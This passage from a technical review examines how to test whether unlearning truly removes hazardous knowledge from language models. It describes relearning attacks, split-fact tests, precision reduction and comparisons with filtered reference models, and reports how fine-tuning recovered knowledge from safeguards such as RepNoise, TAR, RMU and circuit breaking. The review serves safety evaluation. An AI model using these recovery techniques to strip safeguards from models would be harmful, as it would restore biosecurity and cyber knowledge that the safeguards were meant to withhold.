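where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the list of weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, so evaluators argue indirectly. If training on data that doesn't contain a piece of knowledge brings that knowledge back, the knowledge must already have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues used this argument against RepNoise and TAR.

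### Other explanations for a recovery

The argument fails if the model could have learned the knowledge from somewhere else. The obvious risk is leakage, where the supposedly unrelated data contains some of the missing facts. Leakage is easy to overlook, as with the stray biology text in TAR's first retain set.

A model can also deduce a missing fact from related ones. If it learns that someone turned 50 in 1930, it can work out the year of birth. Many simple harmful requests need only general knowledge, which no safeguard is designed to remove.

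Sometimes training restores only the format of a model's answers, not any knowledge. A model that scores 14 percent because it often fails to name an option could rise to about 25 percent by guessing alone. If it rises to 60 percent, it must have known many of the answers. Restored formatting is therefore most likely to be mistaken for restored knowledge when the gain is small and the final score is near the guessing level.

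### Training on unrelated data

RepNoise's developers said that it removes harmful information. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it could then largely answer harmful requests again. In one version of the test, the examples were ordinary questions and answers from Alpaca, a public instruction-following dataset. In the other, the answers had a different persona and tone.

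A hundred harmless examples can't teach a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests, so leakage is a poor explanation. But the tests measured whether the model gave harmful answers, not whether those answers were correct. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that RepNoise did not remove the ability to give harmful answers, but weaker evidence that the model retained any specific hazardous fact.

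The researchers fine-tuned all parameters of the TAR model on TAR's own retain set for 1,000 steps, using the long warm-up that had worked in their other attacks. This largely restored accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, both in TAR's original code and in their own.

WMDP questions have right answers, so this result is better evidence about knowledge than the RepNoise result. It also depends more on the data being free of the tested material. With a batch size of 64, the run processed 64,000 examples, so if 1 percent of them covered the tested biology, it included 640 relevant passages. Searching the retain set for overlap with the test questions would be a sensible addition to such experiments.

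*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used smaller datasets, which are easier to check. The researchers wrote 100 questions about five historical events that are not especially famous, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The answers are names, dates and places, which a model can rarely guess. The researchers asked the model each question in many wordings and counted the fact as remembered if any wording produced the right answer. By this standard, the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct remembered 76 percent of the facts.

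They applied several unlearning methods to this model, then fine-tuned each resulting model for 600 steps. One training set had 200 general questions on other subjects. The other was the retain set, with 400 questions about related events, such as other volcanic eruptions.

| Unlearning method | Facts remembered after unlearning | After training on unrelated questions | After training on the retain set |
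|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2% | 51% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 1% | 40% | 51% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% | 24% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. It seemed to have removed nearly all the targeted knowledge, but further training on 200 unrelated questions brought back about two-thirds of what the original model knew. RMU seemed to remove less at first, but it resisted the further training much better.

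Singh and colleagues propose JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the knowledge being removed, using a loss that changes the weights gently at first. The 200-step and 400-step versions scored almost the same after unlearning, and only training on the retain set revealed that the 200-step version still had much more of the knowledge.

### Relearning some facts and testing others

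Training on unrelated data may fail to unblock knowledge if the unlearning method has blocked only one subject. Training on the same subject is a stronger test, but it can reteach the model what it was supposed to forget. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by choosing independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest.

The evaluator applies the unlearning method to all the facts, then divides them at random into two sets, T and V. The attacker trains the model on T, and the evaluator tests it on V. If the method has hidden all the facts in the same way, training on T may also unblock the facts in V. If it has removed them, the model's accuracy on V should stay at chance after training on T.

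In the main experiments, each dataset had five groups of 157 questions. Deeb and Roger trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, then repeated this with a different test group. They tried six learning rates and tested the model after each of six passes through the data, keeping the best result. One dataset had questions about the years of 20th-century events, another came from MMLU, and a third was a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They filtered WMDP because some of its questions rely on the same fact and others test skills.

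They report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training.

Giving the original model the same training means that both models have had equal practice with the question format.

Suppose the original model scores 70 percent on the 157 test questions, and the unlearned model scores 27 percent. After training on the other 628 questions, the unlearned model scores 62 percent, or about 97 right answers. Guessing would produce about 39. The recovery rate is 62 / 70 = 89 percent. Since a model with no knowledge at all would have a rate of 25 / 70 = 36 percent, it is also useful to calculate the share of the score above guessing that came back:

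(62 − 25) / (70 − 25) = 82 percent.

The actual results were close to this example. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method that lowered general accuracy by no more than 5 percent. In one test, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent, and relearning still recovered much of the forgotten knowledge.

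A fourth dataset contained random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. On this dataset, the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35 percent for the other two methods, which is probably close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning sit in relatively superficial changes to the weights, which are easy to reverse. Testing on invented facts can therefore make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

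The invented birthdays were still useful for checking the test for leakage. The researchers took a model that had never learned the birthdays, trained it on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. Its best score was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The difference probably comes from picking the best of many scores, since the dates were random and the model could not deduce one group from the others.

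They also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 percent. They then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the forgotten birthdays and was 82 percent on the retained ones. The first half of the network had not changed, so the knowledge was still there, and training on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83 percent.

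RepNoise failed this test too. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy on the held-out questions as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

Split-fact relearning only works for independent facts, which rules out many dangerous abilities. Programming skill, for example, is hard to divide into two sets so that practice on one doesn't help with the other. For a safeguard meant to remove a skill such as writing exploits, the method can test the facts the skill draws on but not the skill itself.

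### Precision changes and internal readings

Some tests for hidden knowledge require no training, so leakage can't explain their results. The simplest is to lower the precision of the weights, which many people do anyway to run a large model on a small computer. This rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, which can erase small changes. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the rounded values are 0.1 apart, both become 0.5. Singh and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues (2025) recovered knowledge this way after several unlearning methods. But a method can pass this test without removing any knowledge, just by making larger changes to the weights.

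Evaluators can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the correct answer from a model's activations at some layer. Probes can miss knowledge because activations reflect only what the model computes in response to a particular prompt. According to Deeb and Roger, probes find little in models treated with RMU, but jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

A score well below chance can reveal more than a score at chance, because a model needs some information about the right answer to avoid it consistently. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities and compared the correct answer with a random wrong one. If the model had no knowledge of the answer, the correct one should score higher half the time. In layers 18 to 27 of a model treated with gradient difference, the correct answer scored higher only about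 20 percent of the time.

Mutual information makes this precise. For a question with two equally likely answers and a reading that is right with probability p either way, the information it carries is

1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p) bits.

This is zero at p = 0.5 and 0.28 bits at both p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. At p = 0.2, someone who knows that the model avoids the truth can reverse its answers and be right 80 percent of the time.

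In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) taught a model private details about 400 invented people, then used five unlearning methods to remove some of those details. After one method, a form of gradient ascent, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then restricted its output to letters and digits and picked the least likely character at each step. This recovered up to 97 percent of the unlearned postcodes. Luck can't explain the result, because the postcodes have six characters that alternate between letters and digits, which allows about 17.6 million possibilities.

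Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the correct text. Here it had pushed the correct characters of the postcodes to the bottom of the model's probability ranking, where anyone who knew the method could find them. Lowering the precision of the weights recovered little from the same kind of model, so an evaluator who ran only that test could have concluded that the postcodes had been removed.

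Yang and colleagues looked inside the network for the cause of this kind of hiding. They estimated each neuron's influence on the correct answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. If unlearning erased knowledge, the positive influences should shrink. For most of the methods they tested, the negative influences grew more than the positive ones shrank, which suggests that unlearning had mainly trained neurons to suppress the answer. Further training can disrupt this suppression and restore the answer. The estimate is approximate, but it fits the relearning results.

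### Comparing models that start at different scores

Researchers often summarize a relearning test by the gain in accuracy, which can be misleading when models start at different scores. If one model goes from 25 to 45 percent and another from 45 to 50, the second has the smaller gain but ends with the higher accuracy. Its unlearning was weaker, so it had less to recover. A model that starts below chance accuracy can also gain several points just by returning to chance.

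Xiao, Xu and colleagues ran into this problem in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) when they tested minor component unlearning (MCU), an addition to existing unlearning methods. In their main results, the model without MCU started at a lower score than the one with it.

To make a fairer comparison, they saved each model after every pass through the unlearning data and ran a separate relearning attack on every saved copy. They then compared copies with nearly the same accuracy before the attack and similar general language ability. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Relearning used 80 percent of the facts, and the test used the rest.

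| Comparison | Before relearning | After relearning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results, without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 points |
| Main results, with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 points |
| Matched scores, without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 points |
| Matched scores, with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 points |

MCU reduces the gain by 6.6 points in the matched comparison. On the biosecurity questions, the matched models ended at 29.6 percent without MCU and 25.4 percent with it. The apparent reduction in the main results is larger, at 11.3 points, but about half of that comes from the different starting scores.

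These differences come from few questions. The two datasets have 203 and 144, so the held-out fifths contain about 41 and 29. A gap of 4.2 points on 29 questions amounts to little more than one question. Xiao and colleagues score the probability that the model gives the right answer instead of counting right answers, which reduces the noise but doesn't make up for such a small sample.

The matched cybersecurity models also differed in how long they had gone through unlearning, with 208 steps for the model with MCU and 96 for the one without. In the JensUn experiments, doubling the number of steps made unlearning much harder to reverse without changing the starting score much. Some of MCU's advantage could therefore come from longer unlearning. A developer choosing a method may not mind, because the extra steps take little compute, but it is less certain what caused the improvement.

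### Methods that claim lasting removal

JensUn, MCU and SSIUU are all reported to remove knowledge more durably than earlier methods. Yang and colleagues designed SSIUU to keep knowledge-suppressing neurons from forming. The developers of the three methods ran different tests. The table gives accuracy on forgotten facts after each test, using the 400-step version of JensUn and the Llama results for all three methods.

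| Test | JensUn | SSIUU | MCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score expected from guessing | near 0% | 33% | 25% |
| Training on unrelated data | 3% | 13% | Not run |
| Training on some forgotten facts, testing others | 15% | 14–15% | 26–32% |
| Lower numerical precision | 0% | Not in the main tests | Not run |

JensUn has the widest set of tests. For the split-fact test, Singh and colleagues trained the model on two of the five historical events and tested it on the other three. It answered 9 of 60 questions correctly after 1,000 steps. JensUn also remained effective when they reduced the weights to 8-bit and 4-bit precision. These are good results, especially for a method that trains a model to say "No idea", which sounds more like refusal than removal. The largest model they tested had eight billion parameters.

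The SSIUU results are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues used three-option questions about celebrities and kept only those the model got wrong after unlearning, so every model started at zero. But if the knowledge is gone and further training reshuffles a model's guesses, it will get about a third of these questions right by chance. Scores of up to 33 percent are therefore not evidence of recovered knowledge.

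| Method, Llama-3.2 3B | Trained on 10% of forgotten facts | Trained on 30% of forgotten facts | Trained on harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 73% | 17% |
| Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% |
| RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% |
| NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| SSIUU | 15% | 14% | 13% |

The first three methods clearly failed the split-fact test. None of the results in the last column exceeds what guessing could produce, although gradient ascent reached 64 percent in the same test on another model, Qwen-2.5. SSIUU has the lowest scores throughout, but they are only slightly lower than those of NPO, which treats the forgotten answers as examples of bad responses. Scores this far below 33 percent may also mean only that the model kept its old wrong answers. The internal readings are better evidence for SSIUU, because the right answer came out ahead about half the time,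 as it should if the knowledge is gone.

SSIUU did less well on a second dataset, about invented authors. Yang and colleagues found that the original model's replies contained 90 percent of the correct answer's wording. This fell to 18 percent after unlearning, then rose to 38 percent after training on 30 percent of the forgotten facts. Part of the increase could come from the model learning the style of the answers.

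MCU came close to the guessing level on biosecurity but not on cybersecurity, where it ended at 31.6 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and 36.4 percent on Qwen3-8B. In the full cybersecurity results for Llama, the same base method did better with a different addition, sharpness-aware minimization, ending at 28.5 percent. Xiao and colleagues leave precision changes and jailbreaks to future work.

### What a failed recovery shows

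A failed attempt to recover knowledge is evidence only about the settings and budget tested. The knowledge may be gone, or a longer or different attack may recover it. In the test of JensUn on held-out events, the model answered 3 of 60 questions (5 percent) after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 (15 percent) after 1,000, so stopping at 200 steps would have understated how much the attack could recover.

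A model may still hold a lot of hidden knowledge even when a small test recovers none. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained the JensUn model on two questions about the Salem witch trials, and it answered none of the other 18. By the calculation used for a sweep in which every trial fails, this result is consistent with a true recovery rate as high as 15 percent.

A method could also pass the split-fact test by hiding each fact separately. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hides two facts through unrelated mechanisms, training on one won't unblock the other.

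MCU makes this more than a theoretical worry. Xiao and colleagues found that a model's activations on restricted text vary mostly along a few directions that many facts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes those directions, so training on some facts can restore all of them. MCU shifts the changes to minor directions, which are more specific to single examples. In a simplified model of the process, the share of the change along a direction that relearning reverses is

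1 − exp(−c · σ² · t),

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, t is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If an attack reverses 95 percent of the change along a major direction, it reverses only 3 percent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

This explains why MCU resists relearning, but it doesn't show that the facts are gone. If MCU had hidden the facts one by one, we would also expect changes that are specific to each fact and slow to reverse. Xiao and colleagues partly address this with a stronger attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on the known facts. On a model unlearned by gradient ascent, this attack restored accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity facts to 58.6 percent, about the same as the original model. On the MCU model, it raised accuracy only from 25.8 to 28.7 percent. That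 is encouraging, but the attack still trains on one set of facts and tests on another, so it could also miss facts hidden separately.

Safety may not require full removal. Deeb and Roger point out that making knowledge hard enough to recover could suffice, but they warn that evaluators tend to overestimate how hard recovery is. A developer who can't establish removal can still report how much effort the best known attack needed. But if the knowledge is still in the weights, someone may find a much easier way to recover it after the model is released.

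## Models never trained on the knowledge as a yardstick

Tests on the suspect model alone have to avoid teaching it the facts they ask about. This rules out the most obvious attack, fine-tuning the model on the hazardous text itself. An evaluator can learn from that attack by also running it on a reference model whose training data left out the restricted knowledge. The reference model's progress shows how much the attack data can teach a model that starts without the knowledge.

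A model that has really lost the knowledge should relearn it about as slowly as the reference learns it for the first time. If b(τ) is the cost to recovery at a threshold τ, the ratio to look at is

r = b(τ) for the unlearned model / b(τ) for the reference.

Each cost should come from the best attack settings for that model.

### Three readings of the ratio

A ratio well below 1 suggests hidden knowledge. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, the model treated with RMU regained its biology knowledge in 50 steps, while a model trained on filtered data took 325, so r was about 0.15. *Lost but not erased* (2026) found the same effect in speech models that had learned one language and then switched completely to another. They relearned the first language faster than comparable models that had not learned it before.

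A ratio near 1 is consistent with removal. Selective gradient masking had such a ratio, taking 350 steps compared with 325 or 350 for the two filtered models. But a ratio near 1 doesn't prove removal, because the attack data may be so rich that any model learns the subject quickly, whether or not it has leftover knowledge. Two opposite effects can also cancel out. If leftover knowledge halves the number of steps needed to relearn and some obstacle to training doubles it, r is exactly 1.

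A ratio well above 1 means the model learns the subject more slowly than one that never knew it. Missing knowledge alone can't explain this, so something else about the weights must be slowing the training, such as general damage or the kind of instability that protected TAR. Another attack may avoid the problem. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives a small example. Its networks learned to generate sequences from rules at several levels, and fine-tuning then suppressed some of the rules. A new network learned the lowest-level rules within very few steps, but a fine-tuned network took longer to relearn them because training first had to undo the suppression.

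In the same experiment, longer fine-tuning made the rules at every level slower to relearn. The slowdown began while a simple probe could still read the relevant information from the network's activations almost perfectly. So a model can become harder to retrain before it has lost much of the information. Slow relearning is good evidence of removal only when a model never trained on the knowledge learns it about as slowly.

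### Copying a model that never knew

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how far a developer can avoid these problems by making a model behave exactly like one that never had the knowledge.

They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's predictions on text in both languages. The loss for this kind of copying is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

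KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) · log [P(token) / Q(token)],

where P and Q are the two models' probabilities for the next token. It is zero only when the probabilities are identical. In this experiment it fell almost to zero, so a test of the models' answers would have found hardly any difference between them.

The researchers then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates. At every rate, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the reference model learned it. The researchers got the same result with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to add and subtract but not multiply or divide.

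This is about the best result that unlearning can achieve by changing a model's outputs, and the knowledge was still easy to recover. A never-trained model's test scores are therefore a poor yardstick, since only comparing its relearning speed with the unlearned model's revealed the difference between them.

Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the reference model. It learned Korean at nearly the same pace as the reference, as expected, since its weights had never encoded any Korean.

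Training one model to copy another is called distillation. In practice, developers have no model that was never trained on the knowledge to copy, so Lee and colleagues tried copying models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. The copies relearned much more slowly than the models they came from, and in some cases almost as slowly as the model trained on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the model being copied had kept only 62 percent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 percent of multiplication and division right. Another method's figures were 80 and 1.3 percent, so how well the copy resists relearning probably depends on how cleanly the original separated the two skills.

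Distilling into a new model costs nearly as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before the copying began:

θ (damaged) = (1 − α) · θ (unlearned) + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). To score the results, they placed each model between two anchors:

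robustness = (P − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned).

Each P is performance on the forgotten task after a relearning attack. Suppose the attack brings the unlearned model to 60 percent, the filtered model to 20 percent and the new model to 30 percent. The new model's robustness is then (30 − 60) / (20 − 60) = 0.75, which means its score is three-quarters of the way from the unlearned model's to the filtered model's. More damage made the model more robust, but repairing it took more training. At the strongest setting, the method matched filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

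These are small models, and Korean made up half of their training data, a far larger share than hazardous biology has in any real dataset. When the researchers moved to WMDP and Google's Gemma-2-2B, their method still slowed relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88 percent. Other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015 percent as much text as Gemma's pretraining. In this test they compared their method with other unlearning methods, but not with a Gemma model that had never seen the material.

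### Deep Ignorance

In the largest published comparison of this kind, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without text about hazardous biology. All the models had the same design and training settings and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were higher-quality text with a large share of scientific papers, which the researchers included partly so that the unfiltered model would score well on WMDP.

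The filter used a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from hazardous-biology papers. The strong version removed every document with two or more of these terms, which was 8.42 percent of the web pages and 9.36 percent of the later text. The weak version filtered the web pages the same way, but in the later text it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed to 4.96 percent. Because the classifier processes only flagged documents, using both stages on all of the text adds less than 1 percent to the computation.

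The table gives scores before any attack. It includes a third, much looser filter, and two unfiltered models with safeguards added after training, one with circuit breaking and one with circuit breaking plus LAT. Random guessing would score 25 percent on each test.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity, harder multiple-choice set | WMDP biosecurity, fill-in questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
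| Loosest filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

(The paper's own tables disagree by up to 0.7 points on the harder set.)

Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. A filtered model might also score lower only because it had seen fewer exam-style questions, so O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them barely changed.

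By these scores alone, circuit breaking with LAT does at least as well as filtering. On the fill-in questions, it and the strong filter both scored 24.4 percent.

### The same models under attack

Because of the tie, neither model starts the comparison with an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles that contains no hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, while both versions of circuit breaking quickly stopped working. As with RepNoise and TAR, training on unrelated text had exposed knowledge still in the weights.

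The main attack trained the models on the hazardous papers themselves, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Every model's score rose. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little tampering, while the filtered models stayed noticeably below that level to the end. Under the first of the three readings, this result means that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models outperformed such post-training defenses by more than a factor of ten.

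The filtered models' own result is harder to grade. They are the reference here, so there is nothing to hold them up against except the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues count filtering as tamper-resistant if the filtered model's score stays below the unfiltered one's after the attack. That is a lenient criterion. On the fill-in questions, a strongly filtered model that climbed from 24.4 to 35 percent would still pass, although it would have regained

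(35 − 24.4) / (36.3 − 24.4) = 89 percent

of what the filter had taken away. The researchers are careful to claim resistance and not robustness, and don't expect filtering to survive unlimited training on good data.

How fast the reference model learns also depends on the attacker's data. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the weakly filtered model with documents that the filter had removed, choosing the 80,000 that their classifier rated most hazardous. After 150 million tokens, the model had learned less from these documents than from the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, especially as measured by the fill-in questions. This isn't very surprising, because the WMDP questions come from those papers. The researchers expect that the difference would shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed. Comparisons of relearning speed should therefore use identical data on both models,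 and more than one dataset.

A model that was never trained on the knowledge can still use it when it appears in the prompt. In the open-book test described earlier, adding the relevant abstract to the prompt raised the filtered models' scores from near chance to close to the unfiltered model's score. An unlearned model that matched the reference perfectly would presumably have the same weakness.

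O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text models of one size, without the instruction training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and measured one subject with short questions. They also say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. They are more hopeful that attackers will struggle to collect good training data, which for a real weapon could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. But they add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it.

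Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small set of documents but need no special knowledge to become rude or willing to help with a crime. If so, a model never trained on the filtered material is a sensible standard for unlearning but not for refusals.

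### A public set of reference models

Few researchers who study unlearning can afford to pretrain a reference model, but EleutherAI, the nonprofit laboratory that led this work, has published its whole set. According to the page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the suite contains 18 models, most with checkpoints saved during training, including 101 from the main stage of pretraining.

This lets anyone run the comparison with only the compute needed for fine-tuning. A researcher takes the unfiltered model, applies an unlearning method, attacks the result, and runs the same attack on the filtered models. Because the models differ almost only in their data, a difference in relearning speed can reasonably be attributed to what each one learned before. EleutherAI suggests comparing unlearning with filtering in this way, and invites others to look for attacks that filtering resists less well.

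The suite works as a reference only for safeguards applied to its own unfiltered model. Results on Llama or Kimi can't be compared with the suite's because those models differ in size, data and training. The suite's models also work only in English, don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so they are little use for testing safeguards that depend on conversation. The unfiltered model also has limited knowledge of hazardous biology, scoring 43 percent on the harder questions.

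### Setting the reference's recovery to 1

Comparing whole curves is awkward when there are many methods and datasets. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, reduced the comparison to one number for models that generate images. They trained models to stop producing one class of image, fine-tuned them for 50 steps on 20 examples of that class, and measured how far its share of the output rose. They then divided by the rise for a model retrained without the class:

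normalized recovery = |p(50) − p(0)| / |p_ref(50) − p_ref(0)|,

where p(t) is the share of generated images that belong to the forgotten class after t steps. The retrained model scores 1 by definition. A score above 1 means that the unlearned model recovered more than the reference in the same number of steps, so high scores point to hidden knowledge here, whereas with the cost ratio r it is low ones that do.

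Two datasets gave opposite results. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.315 when models had to forget the digit 1 in a set of handwritten digits, and from 1.329 to 1.529 when they had to forget male faces in a set of celebrity photographs. Four of the unlearning methods were tested on both datasets, and they looked thorough on one but superficial on the other.

Each score comes from 128 generated images, and only one set of whole-number counts fits the published ratios. On the digits, the share of 1s must have risen by about 87 percentage points for the reference and by at most 27 for the unlearned models. On the faces, the corresponding share rose by about 55 points for the reference and by 73 to 84 for the unlearned models. The small number of images can't explain gaps this large. But Mandal and Gottwald ran each attack only once, so the gaps may partly reflect random variation in the fine-tuning.

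The low scores on digits may be weaker evidence of successful unlearning than Mandal and Gottwald take them to be. The reference model was never trained on 1s but quickly learned to draw them, so a model that only lacked the digit should have done about as well. The unlearned models learned much less, which looks more like an obstacle to training than missing knowledge. Gradient ascent, the method that scored exactly 0, created such an obstacle by wrecking the model. The damaged model scored 612 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 21 for the original.

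Normalized recovery also depends on the number of attack steps. If the attack had continued until both models drew only 1s, normalized recovery would have been 1 regardless of what the weights contained at the start. Reporting full recovery curves would avoid this problem.

### When the reference is imperfect

A reference model can make unlearning look more or less effective than it is. If the filter misses some hazardous text, the reference has already learned part of the subject and relearns too quickly. An unlearned model with hidden knowledge may then seem to relearn no faster than a model that never had that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' list of terms caught about 98 percent of the hazardous documents in a labeled test set. If a pretraining dataset contained a million such documents, about 18,000 would still get through, not many fewer than the 24,453 papers they used for the attack.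 The labeled documents were also mostly scientific papers or rewrites of them, so the filter may do worse on other kinds of text.

If the filter removes too much, the reference also lacks ordinary biology and has to learn the basics during the attack. A model that had lost only the hazardous knowledge would then relearn faster than the reference and wrongly appear to have kept some of it. This is a real possibility with the strong filter, since only 44 to 58 percent of the test documents that the list flagged were hazardous. One way to handle both errors is to use two references, one with a loose filter and one with a strict one. If an unlearned model relearns faster than both, hidden knowledge is the likely explanation. If its speed falls between theirs, the test is inconclusive.

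Reference models trained on the same data with different random seeds also relearn at different speeds. Suppose three references reach the threshold after 800, 1,000 and 1,300 steps. An unlearned model that takes 850 steps is within the normal range, and one that takes 300 is not, but an evaluator who had trained only the third reference might have found 850 suspiciously fast. Lee and colleagues report the spread over five seeds in their main scaling experiment, and *Lost but not erased* gives confidence intervals based on several seeds.

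Repeated training runs are rarely affordable for larger models, and EleutherAI's suite has one model for each filter. Those models differ more than one might expect on tests unrelated to biology. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 47.1 percent, the strongly filtered one 47.3 and the weakly filtered one 54.1. With one run of each, there is no way to tell whether the changed data or chance caused these differences, and relearning speed could vary in the same way.

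### References for frontier models

Almost nobody trains a reference for a large model, mainly because of the cost. O'Brien and colleagues paid for all of their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000. The computing power needed grows with both parameters and tokens, so a similar model with ten times as many parameters and thirty times as many tokens would take 300 times as much. At the rental price used earlier, which put one of their runs at about $47,000, a single reference for one subject would cost roughly $14 million. Even at a much smaller scale, Mandal and Gottwald left out the comparison for their largest image generator, with 675 million parameters, because retraining it would have cost too much.

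A developer could instead train two small models, one with the restricted text and one without, apply its unlearning method to the first, and assume that the ratio holds for the full-sized model. But the ratio may change with size. Rathi and Radford found that undoing a defense took a smaller share of pretraining in larger models, and that this share fell fastest for RMU. The gap between unlearning and filtering should then widen with size, so small models would make unlearning look closer to removal than it is in the full-sized model. Running the comparison at three or four sizes would at least show the direction of the trend. Developers often train a series of smaller models before a large one, so adding a filtered model at each size might not cost them much more.

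### Exact deletions that a test can miss

If an evaluator finds no difference between the unlearned model and a good reference, the test may still not be sensitive enough to detect one. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, checked for this by using deletions that were certain to be complete. They trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out one training example at a time, and checked whether standard tests could identify the missing example.

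The researchers often could not detect that examples had been left out of a model's training data. For 7.8 percent of the examples, the deletion showed up only when they looked at more of the network's internal activations than its final layer uses. Other deletions didn't show up in any of the measurements they tried. Poor unlearning can't explain these failures, because the models had never seen the missing examples.

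A toy problem from the same paper shows how a test can miss a deletion. A model learned 256 combinations of 16 colors and 16 shapes, and the researchers retrained it without one of them, such as the red circle. They drew 1,020 samples from the model. Counting the combinations in those samples identified all 256 possible deletions, but counting colors and shapes separately identified none of them reliably.

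Luo and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much an evaluator has to measure. Suppose that each of n possible deletions has its own score, calculated as a weighted sum of d measurements. Let ρ be the largest response of any score to the wrong deletion, as a fraction of its response to the right one. Then

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ²).

The separate color and shape counts amount to 30 independent measurements. With n = 256, no weighting of these measurements can bring ρ below 0.17. In the experiment, ρ was 0.775 with the separate counts and 0.004 when the evaluator counted the combinations.

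These experiments examined outputs and activations, not relearning. Leaving a single example out of training also changes a model much less than leaving out a whole subject, so the failure rates don't carry over to hazardous biology. Evaluators can still take the precaution of running a test on the original model and the reference, which certainly differ, to see how well it separates them before relying on it.

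On the harder multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered and strongly filtered models are only 7.6 points apart. With 868 questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 2.3 points if their errors are independent. That is small enough to distinguish these two models, but a model scoring halfway between them would be only 1.6 standard errors from each, too close to distinguish reliably from either. The fill-in questions separate the models better, with a gap of 11.9 points and a standard error of about 2.0, so a model halfway between would be about three standard errors from each.

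## Shared benchmarks and public attack challenges

Researchers can use EleutherAI's models to compare safeguards fairly on the same base model. But most developers built their defenses on other models and chose their own tests, so nobody could tell from the published results which defense worked best.

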